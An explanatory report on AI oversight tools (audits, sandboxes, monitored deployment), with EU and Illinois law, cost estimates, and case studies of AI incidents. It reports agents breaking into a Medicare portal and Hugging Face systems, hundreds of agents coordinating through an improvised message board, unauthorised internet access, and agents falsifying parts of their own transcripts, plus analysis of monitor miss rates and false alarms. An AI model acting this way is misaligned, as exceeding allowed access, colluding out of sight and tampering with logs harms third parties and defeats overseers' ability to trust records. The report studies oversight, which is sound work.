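The model company can look for misuse across thousands of customers, and it must give the start-up technical information about the model's abilities and limits. The start-up is responsible for the finished product, including the instructions that the hospital must follow. The hospital is responsible for how its staff use the software. A nurse who uses it at work is not its deployer and has no separate duties under Article 26.

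Cybersecurity contracts divide the work in a similar way. Firms in OpenAI's partner programme, such as Accenture and Cisco, can use its cyber models to test a client's systems, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the client does not get access to the model. The partner agrees the limits of the test with the client and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm can use its higher tiers for customers. In an approved managed service, the firm's staff review the finished work before the customer receives it, and the customer never sends requests to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can then hold one known firm to account instead of vetting all its clients.

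The division of duties changes if the hospital modifies the software enough to become its provider. This would happen if its engineers retrained the ranking on local patients in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affected whether the product met the Act's requirements. The hospital would then need its own conformity assessment, technical documentation and monitoring plan, and would have to file incident reports itself. It would also learn much less from the start-up's other 19 customers, because their results would describe a different product.

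The threshold is much higher for changes to the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The start-up would use far less than that to fine-tune a frontier model on a few thousand patient notes, but it would still be responsible for the triage product.

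### Does monitoring expose private conversations?

A request to a triage tool may mention a patient's HIV status, and an engineer asking for help with a program may paste in a company's secret code. Monitoring lets the provider's software, and sometimes its staff, read both. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. Anthropic also requires data retention in its verification programme, and by default people review what the automatic systems flag.

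Providers can reply that software does nearly all the reading. The number of innocent conversations that staff read then depends on how accurate the filters are. Suppose 10 in every million conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches nine of them but also flags one innocent conversation in 1,000. Staff would read about 1,009 conversations per million, more than 99% of them innocent. If a second classifier cleared 99% of the flagged innocent conversations and kept all nine malicious ones, staff would read only about 19. Two-stage monitoring like OpenAI's can therefore protect privacy as well as save staff time.

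Companies also offer some customers stronger protection, though individual subscribers have less choice. OpenAI says its monitoring of agents complies with its zero-data-retention agreements, under which it does not store a customer's content. As a result, it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a task. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and is preparing a system that would let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control.

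These measures weaken the objection but don't remove it, because a provider can detect some attacks only if it keeps records of earlier requests. OpenAI's own system has this difficulty with requests that carry no lasting link to one another. OpenAI can check each request and send an alert, but it cannot combine them into a complete record of what the agent did or pause the conversation automatically. Twenty pieces of a harmful program might then look like the work of twenty people. A provider has to decide how much data to keep about all its users in order to catch the few who spread an attack over several days. The case for keeping records for a long time is much stronger for a model that can break into banks' computer systems than for one that drafts letters.

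### What if anyone can download the model?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, see how people use them or stop anyone from training the model not to refuse requests. Little of the five-part monitored deployment process then remains for the developer beyond the duty to report incidents, which it will hear about only from other people.

Open-weight models also affect the companies that do monitor. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The complaint is strongest if the open models are nearly as capable. If they are far behind, Astra's limits still deny attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere.

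Anthropic expects any such lead to be short. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, the value of staged access depends on how many flaws defenders repair before attackers get similar tools. The first partners found 10,000 flaws, but users are no safer until someone writes the repairs and users install them.

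Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that ordinary uses can still be monitored. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep logs, restrict who uses it and switch it off. The AI Act requires this if the system is high-risk, whatever the model's licence. Patient notes can also stay in the building, which answers much of the privacy objection. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, and cloud companies can refuse to run it, but neither can stop a criminal from running a copy on their own machine.

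For a model that could help with a major attack, the developer has to do most of its testing and monitoring before it publishes the weights. It can train away the model's refusals and test the result, since some users will do the same. It can also offer the model through its own servers for several months to see what people attempt. If it finds a danger during those months that it can't remove, it can still withhold the weights. An open licence exempts a provider from some of the AI Act's documentation duties, but not if the model may pose systemic risks.

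## How well does monitoring catch failures in time?

A monitor is useful if it flags a harmful session while someone can still stop it. Harmful sessions are rare, so most flags are false alarms, and checking them takes time and exposes private conversations.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000, or 100 a day, is harmful. If its monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it would catch 95 and miss five each day. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions would be harmful.

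The provider could set the monitor to flag fewer sessions. If this cut false alarms to 1,000 a day but the monitor caught only 70 harmful sessions, 30 would go unnoticed instead of five. It is usually better to keep the sensitive monitor and add a second, more expensive review, as OpenAI does. Suppose this review dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags. The table assumes that a person spends 15 minutes on each remaining flag and reads for six hours a shift.

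| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions found, out of 100 | 95 | 90 |
| False alarms that reach staff | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 47% |
| Reviewers needed each day | About 420 | About 8 |

The second review makes the work manageable but adds five missed sessions a day. The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on reading time. If the flagged sessions were long agent tasks that took three hours each to read, the provider would need about 95 reviewers a day even with the second review.

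Eight reviewers a day could also be too few to catch harm in time. About eight flags would arrive every hour, enough to keep two reviewers busy around the clock with no breaks. Any sudden rise would create a queue, and a reviewer might open the worst session hours after it ended. The provider could have software pause every flagged session until someone reviews it, but that would interrupt about 100 innocent users a day.

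Some of those users may be doing urgent work. After attackers entered its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AI providers' safeguards could not distinguish its incident responders from attackers, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own hardware.

### What 122 test runs say about ordinary use

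The share of flags that point to real harm depends on how common harm is, and tests estimate that poorly. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same test conditions could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%.

The rate of about 8% in the test runs can't be assumed to hold for ordinary sessions, where people mostly ask for different things under different safeguards. If it did hold, 10 million sessions a day would include about 820,000 with unsanctioned actions. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software setup of its customer products could make it more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during a hacking test. The institute's result shows that unsanctioned actions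 can be common enough to turn up in a small sample, but not how often they happen in a hospital or an office.

The difference also affects how good a monitor looks. In 122 runs of which 10 went wrong, the monitor from the calculation would probably flag nine or ten of the bad runs and none of the others, so its developers might expect nearly every flag to be real. In ordinary use, more than 99% of its flags would be false.

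### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took almost two months to discover a break-in by one of its own agents. On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The Australian government did not notice the break-in either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why.

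Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

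OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. A legal duty to report within 72 hours of discovery could have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If the agent had copied some, the patients could have gone 12 weeks without knowing.

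OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI will now notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

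OpenAI also began monitoring models in real time during tests, with alarms for unauthorised internet use. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, the new measures allowed OpenAI to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 12 weeks, but one quick report does not show how many incidents the alarms still miss.

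The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government responded by accepting all the recommendations of its review, including compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. The government also plans to create a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

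### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, told law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, all without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had reached its data.

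On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, staff found login details that the agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack, which helped the companies realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. It took OpenAI a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents.

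It could have acted much earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
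- On 5 July, another alert led responders to a compromised internal service, which they took offline. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the evaluations resumed.

On 27 June the software raised a real alarm, but the people who reviewed it misjudged how serious it was. The earlier calculation is based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. That may be too optimistic, especially in a hacking evaluation, where staff expect to see suspicious activity.

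OpenAI has since changed its rule for responding to alerts and is extending its monitoring of agents to training and evaluation. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and severe alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, staff who were unsure about the June alert would have had to stop the evaluation.

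An AI agent can still do a lot in an hour. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attackers carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. If 20,000 actions were spread evenly over 48 hours, the agents would have completed about 400 before a decision that took the full hour. OpenAI is therefore also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when staff do not respond to an alert.

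OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after learning what the attack looked like. A better test would include attacks the monitor's developers had not seen. It would also count the harmless runs the monitor flagged, because too many false alarms could make staff reluctant to pause anything.

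The system may also become less effective if newer models' written reasoning reveals less, as Astra's does. If a similar change cut the catch rate in the first calculation from 95% to 80%, the monitor would miss 20 harmful sessions a day instead of five.

OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to find the link. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version in light use and shut it down. A company can only stop the copies it knows about, so it needs an accurate list of where each model is running.

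### Reconstructing the attack

Monitoring records also help investigators find out what happened, but the July attack produced more records than people could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

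The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but returned twice because the first sets of data were incomplete. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They used AI agents to search the transcripts. OpenAI supplied the computing credits for this, about $400,000 worth, for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time.

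Another reason for caution was that the researchers did the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them.

The records were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small, obvious tests of whether they could do it. More careful changes might have escaped notice. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of agents' actions, but none affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately use. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. Either way, a provider should keep a copy that its agents cannot alter.

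The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so its findings do not establish that the new monitoring would have worked. METR has proposed that a fuller investigation look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies address it. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would need to preserve the logs at once, but a company could not sensibly wait for their conclusions before restricting the model.

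### Searching old records

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. The earliest breach was in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged break-ins by their models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

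Anthropic responded by halting some risky tests and training and searching its past records. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the search had covered hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government websites. This is reassuring, but its value depends on how well the search could recognise a breach. A search that catches 95% of breaches would have a 1-in-20 chance of missing any given one, however many transcripts it covered.

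OpenAI, too, found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack. The breach might have remained unknown for longer if Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it. Reviews of old runs can find what live monitors missed, but companies may need to do them regularly instead of waiting for a victim to come forward.

A company may also know about an incident and not disclose it. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had targeted a German wiki until the news agency Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. It regarded the incident as similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for which incidents to report.

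That argument has some merit, since agents misbehave in small ways too often for each case to deserve a public announcement. But it is no reason to make the wiki's owners wait. A company can tell the people affected as soon as it knows, then take longer to decide what to publish.

### A model withdrawn and restored

Monitoring worked better for an internal OpenAI model designed for long tasks. OpenAI withdrew the model after incidents during internal use and had restored access with additional monitoring by the end of July 2026.

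This is close to how monitored deployment is supposed to work, but it was an easy case because OpenAI ran the model on its own systems for its own staff. It could withdraw access without disrupting an outside service, such as a hospital, or recalling copies from customers.

The case is also relevant to pauses, because the withdrawal gave OpenAI time to act on what it had learned from real use. It does not show what share of failures monitoring catches, because nobody can count the incidents that OpenAI failed to notice. The Hugging Face attack happened at the same company that summer, so success in one part of a developer's work is weak evidence about the rest.

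### When a regulator could stop the cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can both demand information about driverless cars and stop their use. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering driverless cars for public use. Companies that test the cars must report collisions within 10 days. The DMV can suspend a permit if it considers the cars an unreasonable risk to public safety.

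Cruise, owned by General Motors, had permission to run a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one of its taxis collided with a fire engine, California's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV could reduce the number of people exposed to a possible fault before it knew enough to justify a suspension.

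On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw at the meeting did not include the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging later from another government agency. It obtained the full video on 13 October.

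Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers it hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Staff had not pointed out the dragging. The regulator's legal right to information was of limited use while the company chose what to point out.

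On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public use with immediate effect, citing the danger from the cars and misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension came 22 days after the accident but only 11 days after officials obtained the full video. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so it could keep working on the software without exposing the public to driverless cars.

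Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. A year later, it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation of the accident and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

The DMV had advantages that an AI regulator might lack. Cruise had a few hundred cars in one city, and after an accident on a public street, the injured person, witnesses and emergency crews can contradict the company. After an AI agent enters a computer system, the main evidence may be logs on the developer's own servers. To act within days, a regulator would need a right to the complete logs, staff who can interpret them, and the power to restrict the model while they do so.

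## Which tool fits which case, and what does it cost?

In the Cruise case, one authority issued the permits and could suspend them. AI oversight usually divides such powers among several parties, so the right tool depends on the decision someone has to make. An audit can help a customer decide whether to believe a developer's claims. A sandbox helps a company that doesn't know what the law requires of a new product. Monitored deployment is suited to finding failures so rare that they appear only after thousands of uses.

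| | Independent audit | Regulatory sandbox | Monitored deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | An outside auditor, whom the developer usually chooses and pays | A public authority | The provider's software and staff; the deployer's staff |
| At what | A company's claims, records and practices | One system, under an agreed plan | Real use |
| When | Once a year, or after a major change | Before sale, for a limited time | From first use until withdrawal |
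| Who can stop the system | The company; the auditor cannot | The authority can stop the test | The provider or deployer; in some cases an authority |
| What it leaves unseen | Whatever the company hides, or changes afterwards | Failures too rare for a short test; products whose makers stay away | Harm that nobody recognises or reports; downloaded copies |
| Legal force at the end of 2026 | New York City requires bias audits of hiring software; Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Voluntary for companies; EU countries must offer one by August 2027 | EU duties bind the most capable models now and high-risk systems from December 2027; most limits on access are voluntary |
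| Usual way of failing | A mild report for a paying client, or a pass against weak promises | Helpful advice to the company but little evidence about safety | Staff misread an alert or reach it too late |

### What each side has to supply

The next table draws on the Illinois Act for audits, and on the EU's AI Act, as it will apply to high-risk systems, for sandboxes and monitored deployment.

| Tool and party | Documents and logs | Access and staff | Money and time |
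|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: provider | Framework, test records and full versions of published documents | Access to all materials the audit reasonably needs; staff to answer questions | The auditor's fee, every year |
| Audit: deployer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sandbox: provider | Application, sandbox plan, test results and logs | Access for officials; staff who can stop the test | Usually free for small firms; up to the actual cost for others; until the agreed end date |
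| Sandbox: deployer | Nothing, unless it hosts a test; then a signed agreement with the provider | Qualified staff who can overrule the system | Staff time while the test lasts |
| Monitored deployment: provider | Monitoring plan, incident reports and the logs it controls | Staff to analyse results and correct faults | Staff time for the life of the system |
| Monitored deployment: deployer | Incident reports; its own logs, for at least six months | Trained staff who oversee the system | Staff time for as long as it uses the system |

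A deployer has no duties under the Illinois Act, and none under a sandbox unless it agrees to host a test. If a company uses only minimal-risk software, such as a spam filter, its one duty under the EU Act is to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's 2026 amendments clarify that it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Illinois Act also requires a large frontier developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. If a model causes harm in its fourth year of use, the report will still exist, but a victim can't sue under the Act to obtain it.

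### What does compliance cost in the EU?

Official estimates of the cost per system are fairly low. In 2021, the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the cost of making one high-risk application meet the requirements at €6,000–7,000, and the cost of verifying it at €3,000–7,500. The Commission also expected a cost of €5,000–8,000 a year, mainly for the time that users such as hospitals spend on human oversight. If a nurse costs the hospital €35 an hour, €8,000 pays for about 38 minutes of oversight a day, which seems little for an emergency department open around the clock. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of such assessments, gave this one a negative opinion at one stage.

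The Commission's estimates leave out the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures by which a company controls design, testing and repairs. Commission staff defended the omission on the grounds that most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). CEPS, a think tank that helped prepare the study behind the estimates, puts the cost of an entirely new system at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it, in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank more critical of the Act, had earlier told small firms to expect total costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

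Both sides can be right about different firms, because the cost depends on what a firm already has in place. Medical-device law already requires a quality management system, so if the triage product is a medical device, the start-up can add the AI Act's requirements to its existing system. If the product isn't a device and the start-up has never sold anything regulated, it may have to build one from scratch. With a turnover of €2 million, it would spend roughly 10–17% of a year's revenue on the system before paying an assessor.

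The Center's estimate for the whole economy is much weaker. It claimed that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025, apparently by applying a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending. CEPS replied that the main costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of the total. Even for those systems, the full 17% applies only to companies that meet none of the requirements in their normal work.

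Assessors' prices are now a better guide to the cost of an outside check than the 2021 forecasts. BSI, a British certification company, lists its daily rates in *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), though it had not yet been able to start work as a notified body under the AI Act. The table applies those rates to a small company with one site, assuming that assessors need four days for the quality management system and five for the technical documentation.

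| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Application | €6,535 |
| Quality management system, four days at €2,390 | €9,560 |
| Technical documentation, five days at €4,356 | €21,780 |
| Annual management fee, lowest tier | €2,720 |
| Total | €40,595 |
| Total after the 15% discount for small firms | About €34,500 |

Even the minimum three days of document review would cost a small firm about €11,100 after the discount, above the Commission's top figure of €7,500 for verification. The daily rate for the quality management system is also higher than the €1,000–2,000 the Commission forecast. Many companies will avoid these fees because the Act lets them assess themselves, but self-assessment still takes staff time.

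Industry estimates are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites the German AI Association, whose 2025 study put the annual cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. At BSI's standard rate, €200,000 would buy about 46 days of document review, so the association's figure probably covers much more than the assessor's bill, or a far more complicated product than a triage tool. The association also represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

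### What do sandboxes and frontier audits cost?

A small firm with a free sandbox place still pays its own staff. Suppose two employees of the triage start-up each cost €6,000 a month and spend half their time on a nine-month project. The start-up would spend €54,000 on their time. Europalov's text of the Commission regulation does not specify the fee for larger companies, but the authority must announce it before participation starts.

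Staffing gives a rough idea of what outside evaluation of frontier models costs. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research provides for six people for four months, or two person-years. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, that comes to about $600,000 before computing. Computing can add hundreds of thousands of dollars. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits. Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend far more, but that money is also meant to build up the field.

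The Illinois Act makes large frontier developers pay the state's cost of administering it. Each owes a "pro rata share", but the Act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If the agency spent $3 million a year and divided it equally among six developers, each would pay $500,000. Companies below the revenue threshold would pay nothing. The Act doesn't set a price for the audits themselves.

### Small firms and large ones

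A fixed cost is harder on a small firm. BSI's bill would be 1.7% of the start-up's €2 million turnover. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, it would be less than 0.01%, even without the discount. A large company also has lawyers and compliance officers, while the start-up's chief engineer may have to write the documentation herself. Slides from the Council of the European Union on the 2026 amendments describe compliance costs as very high for small businesses with limited legal resources.

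The amendments let smaller firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and scale their quality management systems to their size. The systems must still protect people as well as the Act requires. That condition matters because a company with ten employees can sell triage software to 200 hospitals, where its errors can harm patients as seriously as a large company's.

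The value of the relief is hard to estimate. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) forecasts savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but for a package that also covers data and cybersecurity. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings. For example, a hospital might have to run more checks of its own because suppliers documented less.

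### A hospital adopts a triage system

The start-up first has to choose a model. Once the high-risk duties apply, EU law will require a written agreement in which the model company commits to provide the information, technical access and help that the start-up needs to meet its own obligations. If the model company has an audit report, the start-up can use it to judge how well the company controls changes to its models, though no law requires the start-up to read it.

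The start-up next has to decide how to get the product assessed, which depends on whether it counts as a medical device. A sandbox, which is voluntary, would be most useful at this point because the authority could help settle that question before the start-up paid for the wrong procedure. A supervised trial at the hospital would then show whether the start-up needed to redesign the product.

The start-up must next complete a conformity assessment before it may sell the product, unless the transitional rule for systems already on the market applies. Under the EU's amending law, that rule applies if even a single unit was lawfully on the market before the duties begin. If the product is not a medical device, one sale to a private hospital in November 2027 could therefore exempt sales of the unchanged software to 19 more in 2028 from the assessment.

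The hospital then decides whether to buy. Once the duties apply, a public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must assess the effect on patients' fundamental rights before it first uses the system. The assessment sets out who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the software and what they will do if something goes wrong. The hospital doesn't have to order an audit, but it can make one a condition of the contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to make frontier audits part of public procurement, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence.

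For this hospital, a narrow test would probably be better value than an audit of the model company. An independent expert could run the software on 2,000 of the hospital's old cases with known outcomes and compare its ranking with the nurses'. The result would help the hospital decide whether to install the software and which patients to exclude. After installation, monitoring is compulsory and helps the hospital decide repeatedly whether to keep using the software, restrict it or switch it off.

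In Illinois, the frontier safety Act imposes no duties on the start-up or the hospital. The model company may have duties, but the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. Other laws still apply, including federal rules on medical devices. The hospital may have to negotiate with the start-up for incident reports or a right to audit. A chain of 50 hospitals could probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital might have to accept the standard contract.

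### A frontier developer prepares a model with strong cyber abilities

Suppose a large frontier developer expects its next model to find unknown flaws in well-protected software. The table covers the period from the model's training to the first audit.

| Stage | EU | Illinois | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations; protect the model from theft | Disclosure statement and fee, from 2027 | How to guard the weights |
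| Internal use | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk summaries every three months by default, from 2027; safeguards review under a published framework, from 2028 | Which staff may use the model, and with which tools |
| Outside evaluation | Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to it, with exceptions | Voluntary | Which safeguards to add, and whether to delay |
| Release | Signatories give the AI Office a report on the model | Transparency report, from 2027 | Who gets which abilities |
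| Real use | Report serious incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, from 2027 | Whether to narrow or withdraw access |
| Annual review | No company-wide audit | Independent audit, from 2028 | What to change before the next release |

The Illinois audit follows a set schedule, so a developer could release the model in February 2028 and receive its first audit report a year later. The report might show that the company had skipped a promised test of cyberattack skills, but by then customers would have been using the model for months. An outside evaluation before release is more useful for deciding who should get the model, though Illinois doesn't require one. The White House accord's auditor could do that evaluation, but the accord doesn't require an audit of each release.

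Staged access is voluntary in Illinois. EU law requires the provider to reduce systemic risks but doesn't prescribe access tiers, so a developer could release the model to everyone with strong filters instead. The choice also affects when Illinois requires a transparency report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's definition, giving a model to outsiders mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it. Giving it to a dozen banks to scan their own systems probably does count, so the report would be due by then, even if the public can't buy the model for another six months.

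A sandbox would help little at this stage, because it could cover a security product built on the model but not the model itself. The developer would do better to spend the money on outside evaluators before release and on staff to read alerts afterwards.

### How the tools support each other

An audit can show whether monitoring works. The auditor might secretly mix 200 staged attacks into a provider's traffic and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 190, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the monitor catches between about 91% and 98% of attacks of that kind. The auditor should also time how long staff take to act on each flag. Before the Hugging Face attack, the monitor raised an alert but staff let the evaluation continue.

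Monitoring can in turn show that an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer holds. Suppose an auditor accepted the triage software on the basis that it underrates 1% of heart attacks in women. If the start-up's 20 hospitals reported 25 such errors instead of the expected 12, the chance of seeing at least that many at the accepted rate would be less than 1 in 1,000. The auditor would have to look again, starting with what had changed in the software or in how nurses use it.

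A sandbox can test a standard before it becomes binding. Officials might ask nurses on some shifts to glance at the software's ranking, and nurses on other shifts to write down a reason for accepting it. They could add invented patients with deliberately wrong rankings to see which rule led nurses to catch more mistakes and how much time it took. The Commission's regulation encourages authorities to involve standards organisations where appropriate, so the people who write the standards could see the results. Spain has done something similar on a modest scale. It published guidelines, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces to early sandbox experience, two years before the high-risk duties begin.

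These links work only if each tool adds its own evidence. Suppose the start-up tests its software at one hospital, and the sandbox authority describes the test in its exit report. The notified body accepts the exit report, and an auditor relies on the notified body's certificate. The next customer would see three official-looking documents that all depend on data from the same 60 women with heart attacks.

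### Combinations that duplicate effort

The clearest waste is paperwork that repeats the same information for different authorities. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider how to fit Illinois compliance into the programmes they may already have for California and New York. A developer could satisfy all three states with one framework that meets the strictest rule on each point. Likewise, a hospital in the EU can refer to its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, and a start-up can include its real-world testing plan in its sandbox plan.

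An Illinois audit and an audit under the White House accord would overlap if both auditors only checked whether the company followed its written procedures. One firm could do that work once and use the time saved to test whether the controls stop attacks, which the accord calls for but the Illinois Act doesn't.

Having every customer audit the same model developer would be wasteful. If 1,000 start-ups each commissioned tests for biological weapons knowledge, they would pay for the same answer 1,000 times, and the developer's staff would spend much of their time hosting auditors. A single shared audit would cost less and could be more thorough. Each start-up could then spend its money on tests only it can run, such as checking how the model handles its patient notes.

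Repeating a test can be useful, since back-checks like Gujarat's give auditors a reason to report truthfully. A second team adds much less if it runs the same public test questions on the same model without checking the first team's work, because both teams will miss whatever the questions leave out.

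## Can these tools replace a pause?

Audits, sandboxes and monitoring let developers keep building while someone checks their work. Supporters of a pause doubt these checks can keep up with the most capable models. Opponents think a halt would cost too much, and some also object to compulsory checks. Many people inside the AI companies want something in between, where overseers decide how fast development may go.

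### The case for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. They would lift the ban only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and when the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that they wanted a ban, unlike the temporary pause that an open letter had proposed in 2023.

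The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, also wants an international ban. Its leaders argue that anyone who built superintelligence with methods like today's would cause human extinction.

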